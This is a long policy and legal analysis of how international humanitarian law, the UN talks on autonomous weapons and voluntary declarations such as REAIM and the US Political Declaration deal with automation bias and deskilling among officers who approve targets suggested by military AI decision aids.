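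Trabucco and Larsen reply that the tests armies run before buying software can address many of her concerns. They concede that such tests may not examine legal compliance as closely as a review would, and that outsiders can see little of the process. Their argument also depends on the testing happening in time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks in Geneva, warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they test it and that the battlefield has become a testing ground.

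Deciding by category whether a tool needs legal review can also give odd results. The Netherlands and Switzerland say that the review of a missile system needs to consider a targeting sensor when the sensor is a critical component. An army that bought similar recognition software as a separate program could argue that it had acquired no weapon. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), prefer to look at what a tool does. If international law regulates that function, they would have the state check that its forces can comply with the law while using the tool.

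### Would a review examine the user?

A state could review a decision aid thoroughly and still learn little about the people who will use it. Buchan wants reviewers to understand, among other things, a system's training, test results, technical specification and likely effects. Goussac and Liivoja discuss four features of AI that complicate reviews (its many uses, its uncertain reliability, its frequent updates and the role of private companies), but the effect on a user's judgement is not among them.

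There is a good legal argument that the review of a decision aid should include tests of how people use it. Article 36 concerns the "employment" of a new means of warfare, and people normally employ a decision aid by reading its output and acting on it. If trials showed that tired users approved most of its wrong recommendations, attacks on the wrong targets would be a foreseeable result of normal use. Vestner and Rossi, in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, argue that reviews of AI used in targeting must also assess compliance with targeting law. A reviewer probably could not do that for a decision aid without studying the person who has to verify the target. However, Article 36 does not mention users, and a state could complete its review without testing any.

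The usual conditions may not help either. Buchan suggests that a reviewer with doubts about an AI system could require direct human control whenever it is used. That condition would change nothing for a decision aid unless it also specified what the person in control had to check.

Reviews are even less likely to cover deskilling. Buchan thinks an existing tool needs another review only after a material change, and on that view a decline in the analysts' skill would not trigger one. Some states and scholars want reviews throughout a system's life.

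### States outside the Protocol

The United States, Israel and India have not joined Additional Protocol I, while China and Russia have. States that have not joined are still bound by customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from what states do and accept as law. The ICRC's list of customary rules, which Blanchard and Bruun cite, includes distinction, proportionality and the duty to verify targets. A commander therefore has that duty even if his country never joined the treaty.

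The law on weapons reviews is weaker. According to Buchan, the United States reviews new weapons as a matter of policy but denies that customary law requires it to. It also limits these reviews to "weapons or weapon systems", which could leave out a decision aid that is not part of one. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure its weapons are lawful, but has not said that customary law requires them.

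The ICRC derives a duty to review new weapons from Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to "ensure respect" for the law. The United States and Israel are parties to those conventions. Buchan agrees that states must review new equipment before using it, but thinks this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, which starts at the study and development stage and covers all of a state's obligations under international law.

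### Honest mistakes and criminal liability

An attack can break the law without anyone having committed a war crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch one knowing that the harm to them will be clearly excessive. Prosecutors must generally prove both intent and knowledge. An officer who honestly believed software that misidentified a bread van as a rocket launcher did not intend to attack a civilian vehicle. A mistake of fact excludes liability if it removes the required intent or knowledge, and the Statute does not expressly require the mistake to have been reasonable.

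Some courts have accepted less than full intent. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. An officer who knew that a tool was often wrong and approved its targets without reading them might be reckless. But recklessness usually means knowingly taking a risk, and an officer with strong automation bias may not see the risk. A guilty mind therefore becomes harder to prove as an officer's trust in the tool grows.

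A prosecutor might have a stronger case against the people who set the policy. Amoroso and colleagues argue that by using systems known to be wrong in about one case in ten, Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it had no right to attack. They think individuals could be criminally responsible if this amounts to a war crime. A commander who approved thousands of names with that error rate could expect some to be civilians, even if nobody knew which. The defence would reply that every army expects to make some mistaken attacks, and that this is different from aiming at civilians. Much would depend on whether the commander expected somebody to remove the errors before an attack.

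The Rome Statute also makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates that they "should have known" about and failed to prevent. This lower standard of knowledge does not make a commander liable for subordinates' honest mistakes, because the subordinates have then committed no crime.

A claim against a state does not require proof that any individual had a guilty mind. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare has a similar rule, which binds the United States. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each left the check to the others, their combined failure to take feasible precautions could still be the state's violation.

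That responsibility is much harder to enforce. International courts usually need a state's consent to hear a case against it, and the records that would show how reviewers checked a target are often secret. Blanchard and Bruun add that when software contributes early in the targeting process, the reasons for an attack can become difficult to reconstruct. A state could still argue that its forces made a reasonable mistake, which would not be a violation.

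### Is the existing law enough?

In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Russia and the United States have broadly argued that existing law is adequate if states apply it properly. The argument is at least as strong for decision aids, since a person makes each decision and Article 57 already covers that person. General rules also last longer than technical ones. A treaty written around the image-recognition software of 2017 might not have covered language models, but a duty to do everything feasible covers both. Such a duty also lets armies choose whichever method of checking works best.

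The main objection is that the law of armed conflict judges how people conduct an attack, but does not clearly require anyone to maintain their ability to judge it well. If two armies use the same decision aid, but only the first makes its analysts practise without it, both might approve a strike on a bread van that the tool has marked as a launcher. The first army's analyst could have spotted the mistake, so that army failed to make a feasible check. The second army's analyst could not have spotted it, so that army arguably did everything feasible. On that reading, an army that let its staff's skills decline would bear less responsibility for the strike.

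A lawyer could dispute this conclusion. Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, and the Geneva Conventions require states to ensure respect for the law. Either could support a duty to keep reviewers competent. Amoroso and colleagues go further and read existing law as requiring meaningful human control over decision aids, yet they want a new treaty or, failing that, clear rules in national military manuals. Klaus discusses automation bias and deskilling as ethical problems and proposes guidelines and training to deal with them.

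Existing law is strong enough to hold an officer responsible for failing to check a target when there was time. If the officer did check but could no longer see the mistake, only broad duties apply, and a government can interpret them narrowly. The scores below treat the rules on attacks and the weapons review separately because a state may be bound by only one of them.

| Question | Rules on attacks, mainly Article 57 | Weapons review, Article 36 |
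|---|---|---|
| Scope | Yes. They cover everyone who plans or decides upon an attack, with any tool. | Partly. A tool that is part of a weapon needs a review, but states have not settled the position of separate tools. |
| Recognition | No. They mention neither automation bias nor deskilling. | No. It mentions neither. |
| Duty | Partly. Verification is binding, but a duty to keep reviewers able to verify is only implied. | Partly. The review is binding on parties, but a duty to examine the user is only implied. |
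| Measurement | No. Nobody has to test reviewers with the tool. | No. Reviewers may use test results, but need not test people and tool together. |
| Upkeep | No. Nobody has to check reviewers' skills over time. | No. A change in the users does not clearly require a new review. |
| Consequence | No. Responsibility follows an unlawful attack, but a staff with poor reviewers may keep using the tool. | Partly. Reviewers can reject a tool or restrict its use, but need not do so because human review is weak. |

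The rules on attacks score "partly" for duty because the commander who must verify a target has no express right to the time, training or sources needed to do it. This score is the closest call, since Article 57 requires far more than a commander's signature, and a strict court could read it as requiring independent evidence for every target.

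## The UN text on autonomous weapons

Some governments find the existing law too general and have spent years negotiating more specific rules for autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has separate rules for weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. The convention has 128 parties, including all the major military powers, according to the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Several other treaties on particular weapons lack some of those powers.

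In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), whose members represent their governments. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles, which the United States helped to draft, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* recounts. In 2023 the parties gave it three years to write "a set of elements of an instrument", meaning the contents of a possible future agreement, without deciding whether that agreement would be binding. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a clause that all the others want. This leads to weak wording, but gives Russia and the United States a reason to stay in the talks.

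### The draft of 18 December 2025

Box I of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) sets the scope of the other four boxes. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator in ...". This includes weapons whose targets a person has described in general terms beforehand, but not a program that only shows an analyst a probable launcher. *What are LAWS?*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), makes the same distinction and describes software that points out objects to a human operator as having only an "assistance role".

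Under Box III, states "should" ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" by keeping the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations. They should also limit the weapon's target types, running time, area and number of attacks, prevent it from significantly changing its own mission, and make sure it can be switched off in time or disables itself. Most of these measures restrain a machine after somebody has released it. They would do little for an officer working through a ranked target list, who can already reject any entry. The human legal assessment would be more useful to that officer, but the draft does not specify how much time or information the assessment requires.

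The last clause of Box IV explicitly covers the officer's problem. States should "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This clause belongs to a list of measures for "the entire life cycle of LAWS", as do the clauses on realistic testing and operator training. Read alone, it could be mistaken for a general rule on military software because it does not mention autonomous weapons. Under Box V, states should also provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", guidance and training, but only for the use of autonomous weapons.

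Automation bias matters even for a weapon that needs nobody's approval, because the person who decides to launch it and anyone who monitors it and can switch it off can trust it too much. The clause on automation bias is useful for them, but the draft does not apply to a reviewer using a decision aid, who may have to judge the software's advice fifty times in a shift.

### Does a click count as intervention?

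The draft does not define "intervention". Suppose software marks fifty trucks as rocket launchers, an officer approves each one after a few seconds, and pilots bomb them. This falls outside the draft because the target list and the aircraft are not an integrated system, and because the officer's approval came between the software's selection and the attack.

A lawyer could dispute the second reason. Identifying, selecting and engaging a target are separate tasks, and an officer who only clicks "approve" has arguably intervened in the engagement but left the identification and selection to the software. An officer who examined the footage would have intervened in the identification too. On this reading, whether the rules apply would depend partly on how well the officer checked the target.

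The negotiations give little support to this reading, although it is attractive. In the final session, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial, machine-made transcript, Nigeria's delegate opposed text that would permit "nominal or ineffective human involvement". Bangladesh's delegate warned against involvement that was "merely remote or procedural". Both were discussing how people should control an autonomous weapon, not what makes a weapon autonomous. If states still had to ask for more than nominal control there, it is hard to argue that the definition already required it.

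Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, partly answered this question on the last day. According to a United Nations transcript, he read out the group's understanding of the definition hours before the group adopted its report. By then the definition depended on what a system "is capable of", not on what its designers intended. A Patriot battery would therefore seem to count as an autonomous weapon even in manual mode, because it can also fire by itself. Software that cannot release a weapon would remain outside the definition, even if the human approval that follows is only a formality.

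A decision aid that feeds an autonomous drone is a harder case. If the software sends the truck's position straight to the drone and the drone then attacks, the software and drone look like an integrated system, and the draft would cover both. If the drone can attack only a truck that an officer has approved, the officer has chosen the target and the drone only carries out the attack. In another United Nations transcript, a delegate argues that once personnel have determined the specific target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human". That is true if the officer has examined the evidence, but doubtful if the officer has only looked at a summary for five seconds.

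The officer could also approve forty trucks at once. In den Bosch explained that a weapon can attack a specific group of targets without being autonomous, as long as the people behind the attack "have themselves determined" the group, for instance by identifying a particular formation. If they only name a category, such as any rocket launcher in a valley, and the weapon picks the individual launchers, it is autonomous. The forty trucks fit neither description well, because they are specific targets but software picked them. A lawyer could base an argument on the word "themselves", but In den Bosch did not explain how much thought a person must put into determining a target.

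An officer's approval can also have no effect on which targets are attacked. If an audit found that an officer had approved every truck on every list for a year, including trucks the auditors had planted as errors, the same attacks would have happened without the officer, only slightly sooner. The software and drones would in practice be an autonomous weapon with a delay, but the army could call the system human-approved targeting and apply none of the draft's safeguards.

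The design of the approval step could change that result. A drone that cannot attack until somebody approves the target is outside the definition, but one that attacks unless somebody objects within ten seconds is inside it, because it can attack while the officer does nothing. If the approval step is only a setting that a technician could turn off, the drone is arguably capable of attacking by itself and would also be inside the definition.

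Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding what the target is in law, and settling on the particular person or object. Sari concludes that nobody can complete this verification when switching on an autonomous weapon. An officer who quickly approves a target from a software-generated list may accept the legal label and the particular object, such as a truck, but the software has gathered the information and perhaps nobody has assessed its reliability.

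There are still good reasons to base the rules on whether a weapon needs a person's approval. Inspectors could in principle check this, but they could not easily check how carefully the person thought. If the rules depended on careful thought, every army would claim that its officers were careful. A definition broad enough to include target lists might also cover maps and supply software, and would be even harder to agree on.

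An army can escape the rules by adding a button that an officer must press before the weapon fires. The officer's approval could be a real safeguard, but the clauses that might make it one, including the clause on automation bias, stop applying once the weapon cannot fire without it.

### The final session in Geneva

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026, and few delegates seem to have objected to mentioning automation bias. Stop Killer Robots had called automation bias "a threat to meaningful human control". The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed the whole draft as a basis for negotiations, although its list of elements that states must keep did not include the clause on automation bias. Turkey's delegate had "no difficulty" with the clause, partly because the words "as much as possible" called for an effort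 rather than a guarantee.

According to a United Nations transcript, the United States delegate proposed dropping "prevent" and "as much as possible" from the clause, and complained that it was not tied to the use of autonomous weapons. The American version would have covered only automation bias in the use of such weapons, and only where it could increase the risk to civilians. It could not have been read as a rule for other software.

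The same delegate suggested moving automation bias to the clause on interfaces, guidance and training, because it is "fundamentally a challenge for personnel". This is partly right, since an army would have to work on all three to reduce the bias. But in Skitka's study, even a lesson on the bias only partly worked. The move would also have made automation bias one of the reasons for training people, whereas the draft had made it a separate problem for states to address.

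Another change affects human judgement just as much. The December draft would have required states to ensure that people understood what a weapon could and could not do. The American delegate objected that the law of armed conflict contains no such abstract requirement. On 3 September, according to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch presented a revised text and explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so states should instead ensure that the weapon "can be understood". A weapon with a clear manual might meet that standard even if none of its operators had read the manual.

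Delegates argued longest about the human role. In 2025 Israel, Russia and the United States had opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while Austria and Belgium would have preferred a text that included "meaningful", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Before the final session, In den Bosch suggested "control and human judgment" instead. Israel supported the change because the old phrase could imply that a person must supervise the weapon continuously. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" before it could be read as control by a machine.

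Pakistan's other objection resembles the problem of nominal approval. Under the proposed wording, people could control a weapon directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that its use will comply with the law. Pakistan's delegate feared that this determination would replace control. A state could meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if nobody could restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway likewise argued that a decision before launch is not always enough, because the duty of constant care can require people to reconsider when circumstances change.

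Singapore's delegate read an Irish proposal as requiring constant human control, and objected that this contradicts the idea of autonomy. The delegate also argued that constant control is impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds and a person is unlikely to have the "cognitive ability" to intervene meaningfully. This objection is fair, but it applies equally to a decision aid that gives an officer the same few seconds to approve a target, even though that arrangement counts as human control. The ICRC took a middle position, arguing that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself.

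Russia's delegate called the terms "predictability", "traceability" and "explainability" unclear and did not want the text to mention them without definitions. Pakistan's delegate replied that people can judge the effects of an attack only if they can anticipate how the weapon will behave. In den Bosch's text of 3 September kept predictability and traceability but dropped explainability.

### What the group adopted

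On the evening of 4 September, In den Bosch stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that let talks continue without formally missing the deadline. The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch found that the final version dropped earlier drafts' references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also found that the text had been narrowed from international law as a whole to the law of armed conflict. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions.

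It is unconfirmed whether the clause on automation bias is still in the final report. UNODA (2026) lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, but a search did not find its text. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported on 6 September that the text was not yet public.

Indirect evidence suggests that the clause survived in some form. It was apparently still in the draft on 3 September, when Peru's delegate asked the group to preserve the provisions on automation bias, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the removals. In den Bosch, presenting the report the following week, mentioned "a broad range of risk mitigation measures" (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). But the clause could also have been removed after 3 September, as the references to reliability,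 predictability and traceability were within two days, and Human Rights Watch does not claim that its list is complete. Anyone relying on the clause should check the official document first.

States also disagree about what they have adopted. Turkey stated for the record that the elements create no new legal obligations and should not become a step towards a binding treaty. It added that the references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing law. Russia told the preparatory meeting for the November conference that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It also said that states should decide for themselves what forms human control takes, a position that would allow a state to count a click as control.

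Austria called the result "quite below our expectations" and criticised a few delegations' last-minute changes, but still wanted negotiations on a binding protocol to start from the adopted text. In its paper, the ICRC asks for any treaty to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule that the others may target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. These additions would make autonomous weapons less dangerous to civilians, but neither would affect a tool like Lavender, which reportedly marked people for human officers to approve.

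### Two more years

Most states wanted to go further than the group had. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, including 66 parties to the Convention. By the end of the September session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 that supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the Convention's parties, more than half of its membership. In October, 163 states in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, backed a call to negotiate an instrument. The General Assembly decides by vote, so a few opponents cannot block a resolution, but a resolution does not bind states to a treaty. Russia maintains that discussing these weapons outside the Convention would be counterproductive.

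In November the Convention's Review Conference gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument. According to Anews, the group will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

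The mandate, as reported, is for an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, which leaves little room for decision aids. The group could widen the definition, since the December draft allows for later changes. But any party could refuse the change, and the United States complained in September that parts of the text went beyond the scope of the Convention. Buchan's argument that Gospel and Lavender are means of warfare might support including them, but it concerns weapons reviews. Other states could also reply that this Convention deals with weapons.

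A narrower change would have a better chance of being adopted. Negotiators could specify that an approval counts as intervention only if the person had enough time and information to refuse. A drone that attacks whatever a hurried officer approves would then be an autonomous weapon, while maps and report-writing software would stay outside the definition. Alternatively, negotiators could extend the clauses on automation bias, interfaces and training to any software that supplies targets to an autonomous weapon. Neither change would help when a pilot bombs a building that software recommended and an officer approved, because no autonomous weapon is involved.

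At the September session, a lunchtime side event outside the formal agenda covered military AI beyond weapons. States have mostly dealt with this topic in separate resolutions and declarations.

The scores below are for the draft of December 2025.

| Question | Score for the December 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Scope | No. It covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Software built into such a weapon is included, but a tool that only advises is not. |
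| Recognition | Partly. It names automation bias but not deskilling. |
| Duty | No. States "should" take measures against automation bias, and the draft is not binding. |
| Measurement | No. States should test weapons in realistic simulations, but need not find out whether operators catch a weapon's mistakes. |
| Upkeep | No. States should review significant changes to a weapon, but need not check its operators' skills again. |
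| Consequence | No. States must investigate incidents that may have broken the law, but weak human control has no consequence by itself. |

The adopted report also scores "no" on scope, because the definition, as In den Bosch explains it, leaves out software that cannot release a weapon. It scores "no" on duty because it only proposes elements for a future instrument. The other four scores are "unknown" until the text can be checked. If the clause on automation bias survived, the new group could make it binding, but it would still not cover the officer with the target list unless the group also changed the definition.

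## International declarations on military AI

The UN text on autonomous weapons does not cover software that gives an officer a ranked list of targets to approve for attack, but several declarations on military AI in general do. Governments began to adopt these declarations in 2023, when the debate widened from autonomous weapons to decision aids, according to Palayer and Bruun (2025) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. None of the declarations is legally binding, so their value depends on their content and on whether states follow them.

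### The American declaration

The United States developed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which first appeared at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November, and the total rose to 47 later that month, as Vergun (2023) reported in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*.

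The declaration clearly covers decision aids. Its description of AI includes machines "generating recommendations". In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that "military AI capabilities" means weapons, decision aids and even payroll software. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official, helped to develop the declaration, so their commentary is good evidence of what the drafters meant.

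Paragraph G matters most for human judgement. Under it, states should train "personnel who use or approve the use of" military AI until they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems". The training is meant to help people make sound judgements about using the systems and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias".

It is unclear whether paragraph G covers everyone who relies on a military AI system's output. A general who authorises a corps to use the Maven Smart System approves the use of military AI. But if a commander approves a strike after reading a printed summary of its output, a government could argue that he neither used the software nor approved its use. Paragraph G also protects judgement about the system, not about the target. An analyst might correctly judge that a tool works well in open desert and still wrongly accept its identification of a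 bread van as a rocket launcher.

Steene and Jenks describe automation bias as trusting a machine too much and agreeing with its recommendations "reflexively or thoughtlessly". They expect people who understand a system to be less prone to this bias. That is optimistic, since the pilots who shut down an engine on a false alarm knew that the computer's message was not enough reason to do so. Their description also leaves out errors of omission, where the system makes no recommendation.

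Under paragraph I, states should test the "safety, security, and effectiveness" of military AI throughout its life. If the software keeps learning or updating itself, they should also check that its critical safety features have not degraded. Human reviewers are arguably a safety feature too, and they can get worse at reviewing over five years, but the check applies only to the software. Under paragraph J, states should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. This would not cover a decision aid that works as designed while its reviewers approve everything it suggests.

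### Three summits and their texts

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. The first, in The Hague, produced REAIM's *Call to Action* (2023). Its supporters stress human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". They also see a need for research and training on how people interact with AI and rely on it, "to avoid an undesirable effect". This presumably means over-reliance, but the wording could equally cover an officer wrongly rejecting good advice.

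Two experts at the same summit made more specific proposals, neither of which is in the Call to Action. In the panel on decision aids that Woodcock recorded, Neil Davison of the ICRC recommended cross-checking information so that users do not depend only on the machine's output. Jurriaan van Diggelen, a Dutch researcher on human-machine teams, suggested that software present the advantages and drawbacks of several options so that users could be more critical.

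Fifty-seven states agreed to the Call to Action, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023).

At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states supported the "Blueprint for Action", according to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The United States endorsed it, but China did not. The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) lists decision aids for combat operations among the uses that could deserve "particular policy attention", but it requires little of states. It states that personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs" of military AI, but omits that a reviewer also needs to know when to distrust an output. On testing, monitoring, training and exercises, the supporters commit only to further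 discussion.

The third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced the most detailed text on decision aids. "Pathways to Action" emphasises that these tools "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". It adds that the degree of human involvement should take account of the circumstances, including people's training and fatigue. Under this clause, one army might respond to fatigue among analysts reviewing targets at night by shortening their shifts, while another might give more of the checking to the software.

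The Pathways also invite states and others to involve "relevant personnel" in developing and testing systems. Under the training clause, they would "ensure" that operators and their superiors have "a structured training and familiarisation phase before operational use", but this is a request rather than a requirement because the list begins with "we invite". There are also useful clauses on keeping records, reporting incidents and reviewing operations afterwards.

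Fewer states have signed this more specific text. Only 35 of the 85 present signed it at the summit, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, later listed 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan and Ukraine. The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel are not on the list.

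States may have been put off by something other than the detail. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points to the summit's delay and to worsening US relations with both China and Europe. It adds that this was the first REAIM text that neither Washington nor Beijing supported, and that nobody had announced a fourth summit.

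### The General Assembly takes up the subject

These early talks took place outside the United Nations. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, in December 2024, by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions, according to its voting record. Many more states supported the resolution than any of the declarations.

The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) covers decision aids, because it counts "systems that support military operations" as military AI. The resolution mentions the need for safeguards "that relate to human judgment and control over the use of force" only in its preamble, which explains the reasons for the resolution. In the numbered paragraphs that follow, the Assembly affirms that international law applies, encourages states to assess the implications and hold exchanges, and requests a report.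 It does not ask anyone to train users, and the only biases it mentions are those in datasets and algorithms.

The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2025) summarises governments' views. Their concerns include less time for decisions, "excessive trust by humans in AI applications" and automation bias, which the report attributes to "insufficiently trained human operators". This puts too much blame on the operators, because even a well-trained officer can approve bad targets if superiors demand fifty approvals a day.

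Several governments also feared that AI could "diminish the scope for compassion, moral reasoning and human judgment". This concern is close to moral deskilling but distinct from it, because a commander can have less room for moral reasoning without losing the capacity for it. The report's chapter on challenges does not list the loss of skill. The report creates no duties, because it summarises opinions.

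In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, which arranged informal exchanges in Geneva and a factual summary for its First Committee, according to UNODA. The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that experts described the use of Maven in Iran, and that many participants worried that faster decisions would leave less time for informed human judgement. India's ambassador said that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported. That principle would hold people responsible for reviewing a tool's output carelessly, but it would not make later reviewers more careful.

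Participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They agreed on none, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures. In its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Privacy International called for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Such an instrument would help with decision-support tools only if its definition included them.

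Most participants wanted to keep talking, and South Korea's ambassador suggested preparing next steps for the Assembly's autumn session. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the exchanges could grow into a single permanent forum, but that the great powers' reluctance would probably make this difficult. Any resolution from the autumn session would have to be assessed separately, because a new forum would not by itself give reviewers more time or training.

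### Does Washington still stand behind its declaration?

The United States has withdrawn from much of the diplomacy it once led. In October 2024 it co-sponsored the UN General Assembly draft that became resolution 79/239. It was not among the 31 states whose replies the Secretary-General published in June 2025. It declined to endorse the Pathways in February 2026 and stayed away from the Geneva exchanges that June.

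Washington is not known to have announced that it has withdrawn or reaffirmed its endorsement of the Political Declaration, and refusing a newer text does not cancel that endorsement. In the autonomous-weapons talks of September 2026, the American delegate still treated automation bias as a matter of guiding and training personnel, much as paragraph G does. The declaration therefore seems to remain formally in place, with little visible support from the government that launched it. It is weak evidence of what American forces do today, and the Pentagon's own rules are a better guide.

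### Who should learn what

Four of the texts have a clause on what military users should understand, but as worded, a government could meet some of these clauses without training anyone.

| Text | What its supporters do | Who should learn | What they should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, 2023 | "Recognise" a need for research, education and training | Personnel who use AI | Its characteristics, its possible consequences, and how to interact with it and rely on it |
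| Political Declaration, 2023 | Agree that states "should ensure" training | Personnel who use AI or approve its use | Its capabilities and limitations |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | "Acknowledge" what personnel should be able to do | "Relevant personnel" | To understand, explain, trace and trust its outputs |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | "Invite" states and others to ensure training | Operators and those in the chain of command | Its capabilities and limitations |

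The Political Declaration has the strongest wording on training, and the Pathways are clearest about who should receive it. They include the chain of command, which covers a commander who approves a strike even if he never used the software. But none of the four texts includes a way to find out whether the training worked, so a ministry could report that it had trained its analysts without knowing how many errors they catch.

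The Pathways mention "qualification and/or certification, where appropriate", but as part of testing the systems. A ministry could extend this to the people who use them, but the clause does not require it to.

Neither the four texts nor resolution 79/239 mentions loss of skill. The familiarisation phase in the Pathways takes place before operational use, when an experienced analyst still has her skill. If she can no longer recognise an ordinary truck five years later, her army will still have complied with the clause. A lack of evidence may explain the omission in the 2023 and 2024 texts. It explains the omission less well in the Pathways, which appeared the year after the Polish colonoscopy study.

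Applied to the five texts, the six questions give these scores.

| Question | Call to Action | Political Declaration | Blueprint | Pathways | Resolution 79/239 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recognition | Partly. It mentions reliance on AI. | Partly. It names automation bias. | No | No | No |
| Duty | No | No | No | No | No |
| Measurement | No | No | No | Partly. Personnel should take part in testing, but there is no pass mark. | No |
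| Upkeep | No | No. States should monitor the software, not its users. | No | No. States should update risk assessments, but need not retest users. | No |
| Consequence | No | No. States should be able to switch off a faulty system. | No | No. Reports follow incidents, not weak review. | No |

The Call to Action's score of "partly" is generous, because the text does not specify which effect of reliance is undesirable. The Political Declaration's "no" on duty was the hardest score to settle. Its endorsers state that they "will" implement its measures, which is a firmer promise than any in the REAIM texts, but the commitment is political and nobody can enforce it.

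### Can voluntary texts change what armies do?

Supporters of voluntary texts argue that governments need common terms and habits before they can agree on law. Steene and Jenks call the declaration a first step, after which the endorsing states would meet to share lessons and good practice. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, add a technical reason for starting with voluntary measures. Arms control treaties have relied on physical measurements that both sides accept. Inspectors once used a neutron detector to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable method exists for AI, so Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for agreed limits and point to measures that build confidence through openness and cooperation.

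Some evidence suggests that shared ideas can spread in this way. Bode argues that human control has become a "soft legal norm" because so many voluntary texts endorse it. Kahn notes that automation bias appears in both the Political Declaration and the UN draft on autonomous weapons, and sees growing recognition of the problem. But the texts that deal most directly with decision aids, the Blueprint and the Pathways, do not mention automation bias even though they came after the declaration, so any norm that is forming has not yet reached them.

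Bode also warns that states agree on human control only in general terms and that its substance remains unclear. The problem arises in one of her own examples, the declaration's clause on oversight by senior officials. She cites it as a commitment to human control, but Steene and Jenks point out that it covers the development and deployment of military AI, not its use. An official could therefore fulfil it before any analyst uses the system.

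Critics can object that voluntary promises change little when states don't have to report on them. The Political Declaration goes furthest towards reporting, since its endorsers promise to "release appropriate information" about how they implement it. But each state decides what is appropriate, with no deadline, common format or outside reviewer. Steene and Jenks add that the clause on making AI auditable is meant for audits by a state's own defence personnel. The exchange of good practice could also spread poor practice. If ten armies compare their training courses and none has measured whether its reviewers catch errors, they may all choose the course that is easiest to run.

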